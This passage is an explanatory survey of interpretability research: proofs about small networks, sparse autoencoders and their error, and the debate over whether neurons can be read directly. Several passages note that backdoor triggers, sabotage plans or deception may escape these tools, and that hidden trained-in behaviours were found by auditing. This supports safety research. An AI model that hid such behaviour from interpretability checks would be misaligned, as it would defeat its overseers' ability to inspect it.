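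Their models also lacked MLPs, which are harder to compress. Any number of linear layers can be multiplied together into one, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this stops working once a ReLU stands between the layers, so every layer's parameters count. They compressed one MLP of 512 neurons, in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate an integral. Knowing this let them bound the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. However, the result depends on a task whose mathematics people already understood.

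Proofs can also expose explanations that only seem complete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had published conflicting explanations of such networks. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, it could guarantee no more than 0 percent accuracy for any network. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and took about a third as long as running every input.

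The new proof guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks either, and inspection showed that many of these did not work as the explanation described. Interventions on the networks' internals, the usual test, had been less revealing, because they gave similar results even in a network where the earlier explanation could not be true. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have guaranteed less than it could have.

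So far, people have written these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck for larger models and proposes deriving the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Another option is to prove less, as *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. It certifies statements about a transformer's attention for all inputs within a limited distance of a given one. That could make a finding about a single prompt more trustworthy, but a backdoor's trigger might lie outside the certified region.

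### Settling for less than proof

The commenter became less hopeful about strong arguments that fall short of proof, partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. But they go too far in treating anything short of certainty as a retreat from the ambitious goal. ARC has defined a target that doesn't require proof and still covers a model's whole computation.

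ARC asks for an estimate of a model's accuracy that people deduce from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate may turn out wrong, so people don't have to assume the worst about every gap in the explanation. ARC measures surprise in bits, and adds up the bits for each apparent coincidence that people have to check in the weights and for anything about the accuracy that remains surprising afterwards. It counts the model as fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model, the same quantity that Greenblatt uses.

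ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny models to practise on. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these that ARC describes has 10 parameters, handles two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of it takes 40 bits, of which 14 are for checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for confirming that two further pairs are equal to within about one part in 2,000. This total plausibly matches the number of bits training needed to select the model, so ARC considers the model fully understood.

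ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter model that handles three numbers, but not a 432-parameter model that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of the larger model's 16 neurons do. They keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving one number out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in ARC's approximations matter more as the neurons become more complicated. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate this model's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

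The difficulty may not grow in proportion to size, because this task had to fit into 16 neurons, and a larger network with room to spare might be less tangled. But language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so, as ARC points out, anyone who wants to understand a language model completely will practically have to understand models like this one first.

ARC has since had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate such a network's average output with less computation than running it on many sampled inputs. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have also set up a contest that starts with random networks, because trained ones, the ultimate goal, are "remarkably hard". In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August 2026,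 Hilton still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

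## Splitting activations into features, and the error that remains

ARC cannot yet fully explain a network with 432 parameters, so researchers who study language models with billions of parameters accept approximations from the start. They first split the activations into features, and since 2023 their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE approximates each activation as a sum of features. The difference between the activation and that sum is the reconstruction error, which an explanation built only on the features leaves out.

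### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, called the code. The second, the decoder, turns the code back into a vector x̂, which should be as close to x as possible:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are grids of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each number in the code is the strength of one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature of the model. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The decoder therefore adds up directions in proportion to the latents' strengths, as the model does according to the superposition hypothesis.

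To train the SAE, researchers record a model's activations on a large amount of text and adjust E, D, b and c to lower this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than the activations have dimensions could copy its input. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that this would not help anyone interpret the model. Each direction must have a fixed length, such as 1, or training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

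The two-neuron layer described earlier has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5, the activations are x = (0.75, 0.43). Suppose an SAE has the three correct directions in its encoder and decoder, every number in b is −0.25, c is zero and λ is 0.5.

1. The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets 0.75, 0 and −0.75.
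2. It adds −0.25 to each, which gives 0.5, −0.25 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The code is (0.5, 0, 0).
3. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 0.5, so x̂ = (0.5, 0).
4. The leftover error is x − x̂ = (0.25, 0.43).

The SAE has found feature 1 at half its true strength and missed feature 2, although its dictionary contains the right direction for both. A cleverer encoder would not help, because the correct code has a higher loss:

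| Code | Leftover error | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 (the true strengths) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75, 0, 0 | (0, 0.43) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

No other code for this activation has a loss below 0.50. A smaller λ would bring feature 2 back, but it would also let more latents be active at once, which makes the code harder to read.

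Researchers call the underestimate of feature 1 "shrinkage". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) address it with TopK, a design that drops the penalty, keeps only the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and b = 0, TopK would give the code in the second row of the table, which is more accurate but still misses feature 2. A fixed k also gives every token the same number of active latents, however complicated the token is. Shi and colleagues describe a variant, BatchTopK, that shares the active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others.

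### What a small error costs

The simplest measure of an SAE's error is the share of variance it explains:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the model's average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. But this measure treats every part of the activation alike, while the later layers of the model may depend heavily on a small part and ignore a large one. Researchers therefore also put x̂ into the model in place of x, let the model finish its computation, and see how much worse its predictions become. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

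loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L₁ is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. The two measures can disagree. In *ReSAE* (2026), a new type of SAE explained less of the variance than a standard one, yet the model predicted text better with the new SAE's reconstructions than with the standard one's when they replaced activations at several layers at once.

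The best-known measurement of how much this error harms a model's predictions comes from GPT-4. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from one layer five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. Gao and colleagues distrust this score because replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They instead estimated that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted would take 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) also gives a figure of roughly a tenth.

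So the missing 1.8 percent was as large as GPT-4's entire gain from the last nine-tenths of its training computing power. This is consistent with the earlier calculation using Greenblatt's criterion, in which a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would recover 97 percent of the loss. The GPT-4 test also replaced the activations at only one layer. Explaining the whole model requires decomposing every layer, which adds more sources of error.

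A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results on GPT-4. For 32 active latents per token, it puts the unexplained share of the variance at 30 percent with 16 million latents, 25 percent with a billion and 22 percent with a trillion. The share never falls below 20 percent in the formula. Estimates for a trillion latents are unreliable because the formula was fitted to dictionaries of at most 16 million, but the fit was substantially better with this floor than without it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that an SAE cannot represent. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

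### What is in the error

If the error consisted only of features that the SAE had not learned yet, a bigger SAE would eventually remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models. They tried to predict the error vector from the original activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed grid of numbers. A missing feature should make the error partly predictable, because it adds the same direction to both the activation and the error.

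About half of the error was predictable, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. The error vector's length was easier to predict than its direction, with the activation accounting for 70 to 95 percent of the variation in squared length. Larger SAEs had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size when the number of active latents per token was held fixed. In other layers it may have shrunk somewhat. If the trend continues, just making SAEs larger will always leave some error, much like the floor in the formula for GPT-4.

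Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the unpredictable part may still contain some missing features. Putting either part back into the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

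Two attempts to reduce the remainder had limited success. A more thorough search for the best code cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely reduced the unpredictable part. SAEs on earlier components of the model could predict up to about 10 percent of the total error, which may help researchers trace computations from layer to layer.

Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether the errors are unusually damaging. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that inserting a reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they compared the error with a more realistic change, the difference between two of the model's own activations. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other changes along directions the model uses.

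### Rare features go missing first

The largest published dictionary for a Claude model shows which features an SAE leaves out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, averaging fewer than 300 active latents per token. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

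| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Amodei's "more than 30 million features" comes from the last row. Only about 12 million of those features were live. If even a small model contains a billion concepts, as he believes, the SAE had found closer to 1 percent of them than 3 percent. Some of the latents counted as dead may have activated only very rarely.

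Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that whether a concept got its own latent depended on how often the word occurred in text. With 12 million live latents, a concept had an even chance of getting its own if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. In the two smaller SAEs, the frequency needed for an even chance was also roughly one over the number of live latents. Finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should therefore take about a billion live latents.

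This follows from the training loss, which is an average over all tokens. A latent active on one token in a thousand lowers the average a million times more than an equally helpful latent active on one in a billion. When the dictionary has room for only some features, training fills it with the common ones.

An experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents. The most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK,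 recovered 43 percent. The first three could explain so much of the variance with so few features because the most common 9 percent of features accounted for about 59 percent of all the activity.

Even when every feature was equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, though they still explained about 67 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all the features.

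SAEs tend to miss the rarest features first, and these may include some that matter for safety. Deception as a general topic is common in fiction and news, and Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. They warn against reading much into these, since a model can know about lying without lying. But a plan to sabotage one kind of task, or the trigger of a backdoor, might appear only once in billions of tokens. If it never appears in the SAE's training text, learning a latent for it would not reduce the loss. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on ordinary text, without any of the conversations Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude.

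When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, a combination of other latents can still represent it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary would have to know which combination to look for, and would be unlikely to guess it for a behaviour nobody had anticipated.

Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

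### Whether the features are the model's own

A complete dictionary would be useful for reverse engineering only if its entries were the units the model computes with. The San Francisco latents give one reason to doubt that they are, because they show feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger SAE. The model may have eleven San Francisco features, or it may have one that the larger SAE has divided.

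The two-neuron example shows how an SAE can learn a latent that matches no single feature of the model. If the dictionary had a fourth direction, (0.87, 0.5), a single latent with this direction, at strength 0.87, would reproduce the activation (0.75, 0.43) exactly. The penalty would be only 0.43, so the loss would be lower than for any code in the earlier table. If features 1 and 2 often occurred together in these proportions, training would favour this combined latent over separate latents for the two features.

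More generally, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well, even with a fixed dictionary. Having to learn the dictionary too gives the SAE more freedom, and the result can then depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data each time and changing only the random initialization. The runs shared only 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a full list of the features the model uses.

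The disagreement between runs may matter less than that figure suggests, at least for explaining typical behaviour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones have little effect individually. Different runs often seem to find the same small region of activation space and divide it up differently. But most of the unstable features respond to rare surface patterns in text, and a backdoor's trigger could be such a pattern.

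In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on them. The randomised networks had learned nothing, so the SAEs should have found nothing of interest. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and tried to use the explanation to recognise further examples. In many cases, especially with the larger models, it scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

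One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves this structure. However, latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. SAEs therefore pick up something learned in training, but the standard interpretability score doesn't measure it.

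Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on Gemma-2-2B, keeping part of the SAE random instead of the model. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in how well a few latents could identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72). In one version, each latent's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point, but in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions that still allows it to align substantially with a real feature. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the scores are poor measures of SAE quality than that the latents fail to capture real features.

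### Google DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. The task was to recognise when users of the chat model Gemma 2 9B intended harm, even if a jailbreak disguised the request. The team used about 4,000 prompts for training and held back 3,850 from other sources for testing, including jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes not seen in training.

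Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from activations. They expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts. They thought an SAE might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. No single latent could separate even the training examples well. A classifier with about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

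Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on x̂ instead of x, so that it could use everything in the reconstruction. Its score fell by at most 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the SAE's extra training on chat data. For the unfamiliar prompts, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 0.1 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

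One possible explanation for the result is that harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. Another is that the SAE may have missed or distorted some of those concepts. Smith and colleagues suspected a bit of both, and didn't think their experiment alone justified changing course. But other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

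Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. Later that year, Google DeepMind turned away from ambitious reverse engineering more broadly.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe can detect only concepts that someone has thought to label. Templeton and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage over probes for this reason. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it then provides millions of candidate features, and one or two well-chosen prompts are often enough to find the relevant ones. In one experiment on deception, they found an active feature for internal conflict, which they might not have thought to look for.

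While inspecting an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent performance. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling failures. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such accidental patterns with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

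An SAE doesn't have to be as good for discovering problems as it does for reverse engineering a model. A latent that points an investigator towards a real problem is useful even if it is split, incomplete or absent from the next training run, because the investigator can confirm the problem by other means. But an SAE used this way can't provide evidence that there is nothing more to find.

Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool and introduces a version called the turn-averaged SAE. Other researchers keep reducing the error. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better reconstructions than the leading SAEs in a standard benchmark, on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. It also reports more stable features.

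In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), SAEs with 16,000 latents recover between 97 and 99 percent of the loss on Gemma-2-2B. A variant that first discards a "quiet" component of the activations recovers 89 to 94 percent. Adding that component back raises the figure to 99 percent, but restores part of the activation without explaining it. Scores in this range are hard to interpret without a comparison like that of Gao and colleagues, who found that a score of 98.2 percent on GPT-4 was equivalent to a tenfold cut in computing power. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is in practice.

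In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher agarriga calls SAEs the best attempt so far at decomposing the concepts in a language model, but admits that they had not helped at all in the writer's own research. Agarriga argues that finding those concepts is the only way to make progress towards full understanding. Some researchers disagree, and think the model's own neurons may be good enough.

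## Whether neurons can be read directly

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's own neurons seemed too tangled to study. If superposition is the cause, researchers have to untangle the network before they can learn much from its parts. Nick Cammarata, who helped develop this view, now thinks it was wrong.

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that most neurons in modern language models make sense as they are. If he is right, researchers could study a model directly, without an SAE. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Two staff at his employer, Goodfire, told the podcast Latent Space that the company sells interpretability to businesses, so it has an interest in the answer.

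### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and others presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. When Cammarata looked at the same images again and asked himself what single thing they might show, he thought within seconds of a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

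Other images support the new description. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These checks matter because a common theme is easy to find after the fact. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Unlike the V shape, a theme that broad excludes almost nothing.

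On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. So even when this neuron responds strongly, later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish between a cat, a car and a pool table.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and acquires related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a sensible extension of the one before, even though the first and last seem unrelated when seen alone. Superposition, by contrast, puts unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

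Cammarata also rejects the circuit he and Olah had used to introduce superposition. In InceptionV1, a car detector in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

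In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied the model could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100 percent of the retrained model's last-layer neurons easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design without these improvements, the deep layers were messy again, but the least legible neurons he could find had expanded to cover neighbouring concepts.

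He also trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and found it legible at every size. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because superposition predicts that a small network will represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron, but the neurons in these small networks represented broader concepts instead.

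The result seems to conflict with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which packed five features into two dimensions. But those features were independent of one another, so no broader concept could stand in for several of them. Real concepts are related, and a network with too few neurons to represent each breed of dog separately can use one neuron for all dogs. Language models may not always be able to save neurons this way. InceptionV1 only has to sort pictures into a thousand categories, while a language model has to keep track of facts, grammar, code and the course of a conversation.

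### From legible neurons to a near-term forecast

Cammarata builds a much larger claim on these findings, in four steps, which thezvi, a blogger who reviewed the essay and its reception, quotes in full:

1. Networks learn almost entirely by generalization, so nothing prevents researchers from studying them as they are.
2. With modern models and tools, such research goes much better than most people expect.
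3. Understanding compounds. Each neuron that someone explains limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each answer does in a crossword, so the work gets easier as it goes on.
4. Studying a network's own mechanisms may be most of what interpretability needs, and interpretability may be far more tractable than people have assumed, possibly in the near term.

Cammarata calls the last step "highly speculative". The third step leads him to conclude that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Deceptive behaviour, for example, probably has many building blocks whose details matter for safety, and someone looking only for "deception" would have to pick it out from many neurons they don't recognise. He also expects large models to be easier to understand in one respect, because their neurons are more specific. He describes one that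 tracks the feeling of vindication when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

Cammarata's crossword comparison also weakens his case, because a wrong answer in a crossword limits its neighbours too, and nobody notices until another answer doesn't fit. Cammarata himself says that experts misread the cat and car neuron for years, and that the mistake helped send much of the field in the wrong direction. Explanations can build on one another only if most of them are right.

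### Why 1.7 percent became 90 percent

The second step depends on language models. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. By his estimate, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

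In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero. In newer models such as Qwen3-32B, a neuron multiplies a gate, which determines how far the neuron is switched on, by a second number that can be positive or negative, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts the same vector when it is negative. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

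*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 XL, 1.7 percent of neurons scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, 0.2 percent did.

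| Study | Model | What the neuron had to do | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Have an explanation that predicts its activations token by token | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | Have one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, counted by pole | Have one main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

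The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, is the most useful comparison because the model is the same as in 2023. With a random sample of 500, chance would shift the result by only about 4 points either way, so nearly all of the difference between 1.7 and 70 percent must come from better tools and an easier question.

It's hard to tell how much comes from each. A neuron that responds to sarcasm could have one clear job and still fail the 2023 test if nobody could predict how strongly each word would activate it. By Cammarata's standard, the "iy" neuron has one job with offshoots, but an explanation that mentioned only "iy" would predict no activation for "do it yourself". Counting poles separately also raises the success rate, since a neuron whose two poles have different jobs counts as two successes. thezvi warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable.

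Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations he includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, so he counts more jobs for it when he lowers the threshold. Some of its jobs looked unrelated only because his tool considered the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In small samples he studied more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

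IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is partly a dispute about words, but it matters in practice because someone who inspects a model for danger needs to know everything that activates a neuron, whether or not those things count as one meaning. An offshoot is easy to leave off a label, and people will look for it only if they know how the neuron developed.

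The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so 2 to 4 percent is 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody understands.

### Labels that fail on new text

A neuron's label can be wrong even when everyone who sees the evidence agrees with it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and asked people to look for a pattern. People often found a clear one, but when the sentences came from a different dataset, they often found a different and equally clear pattern for the same neuron.

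This happens because any dataset covers only a small part of what people write, and the strongest examples within it tend to resemble one another. The cat and car neuron would create the same illusion in a collection of animal photographs, where it would look like a detector for pointed faces and researchers would not see its response to cars.

People can even find patterns where a network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, because of faulty statistics, found brain activity that appeared to predict social emotions. Heap and colleagues found a similar problem when SAEs are applied to randomised models, and Méloux and colleagues report it for probes and other methods too. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence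 until someone has tested it against an alternative.

Researchers can check a neuron's label by looking at what the neuron does to the model's output, as Cammarata recommends. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", but now asks what each one lets through and what it blocks.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

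Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Their finding supports Cammarata's view and comes from outside his company. However, it only covers what a neuron contributes at one moment, so the same neuron could still do different jobs at different times.

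*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons also have practical uses. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

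Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

They first measured how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. This removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations and raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

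Tigges and colleagues consider this a modest effect. At the rate assumed earlier for how loss falls with computing power, the resulting loss would match that of a model trained with about 56 percent of the computing power. That is much less damage than the SAE did to GPT-4. But the two tests differ, because this one keeps the exact activations of the remaining neurons without explaining them.

The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has so many more neurons than the smallest that it still needed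 about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron is easier to interpret in a larger model, explaining how the model handles one token involves more of them.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

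AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. In one test, a language model that saw only the description predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because the description "Colorado" only has to separate passages about Colorado from passages about anything else. One Colorado neuron also activates, though rarely, on text about tornadoes, and a description that omitted this could still score very well.

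An accuracy of 95 percent also means less when strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the language model misclassifies 5 percent of those passages and 5 percent of the rest. In a million passages, the model would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out about 50,000.

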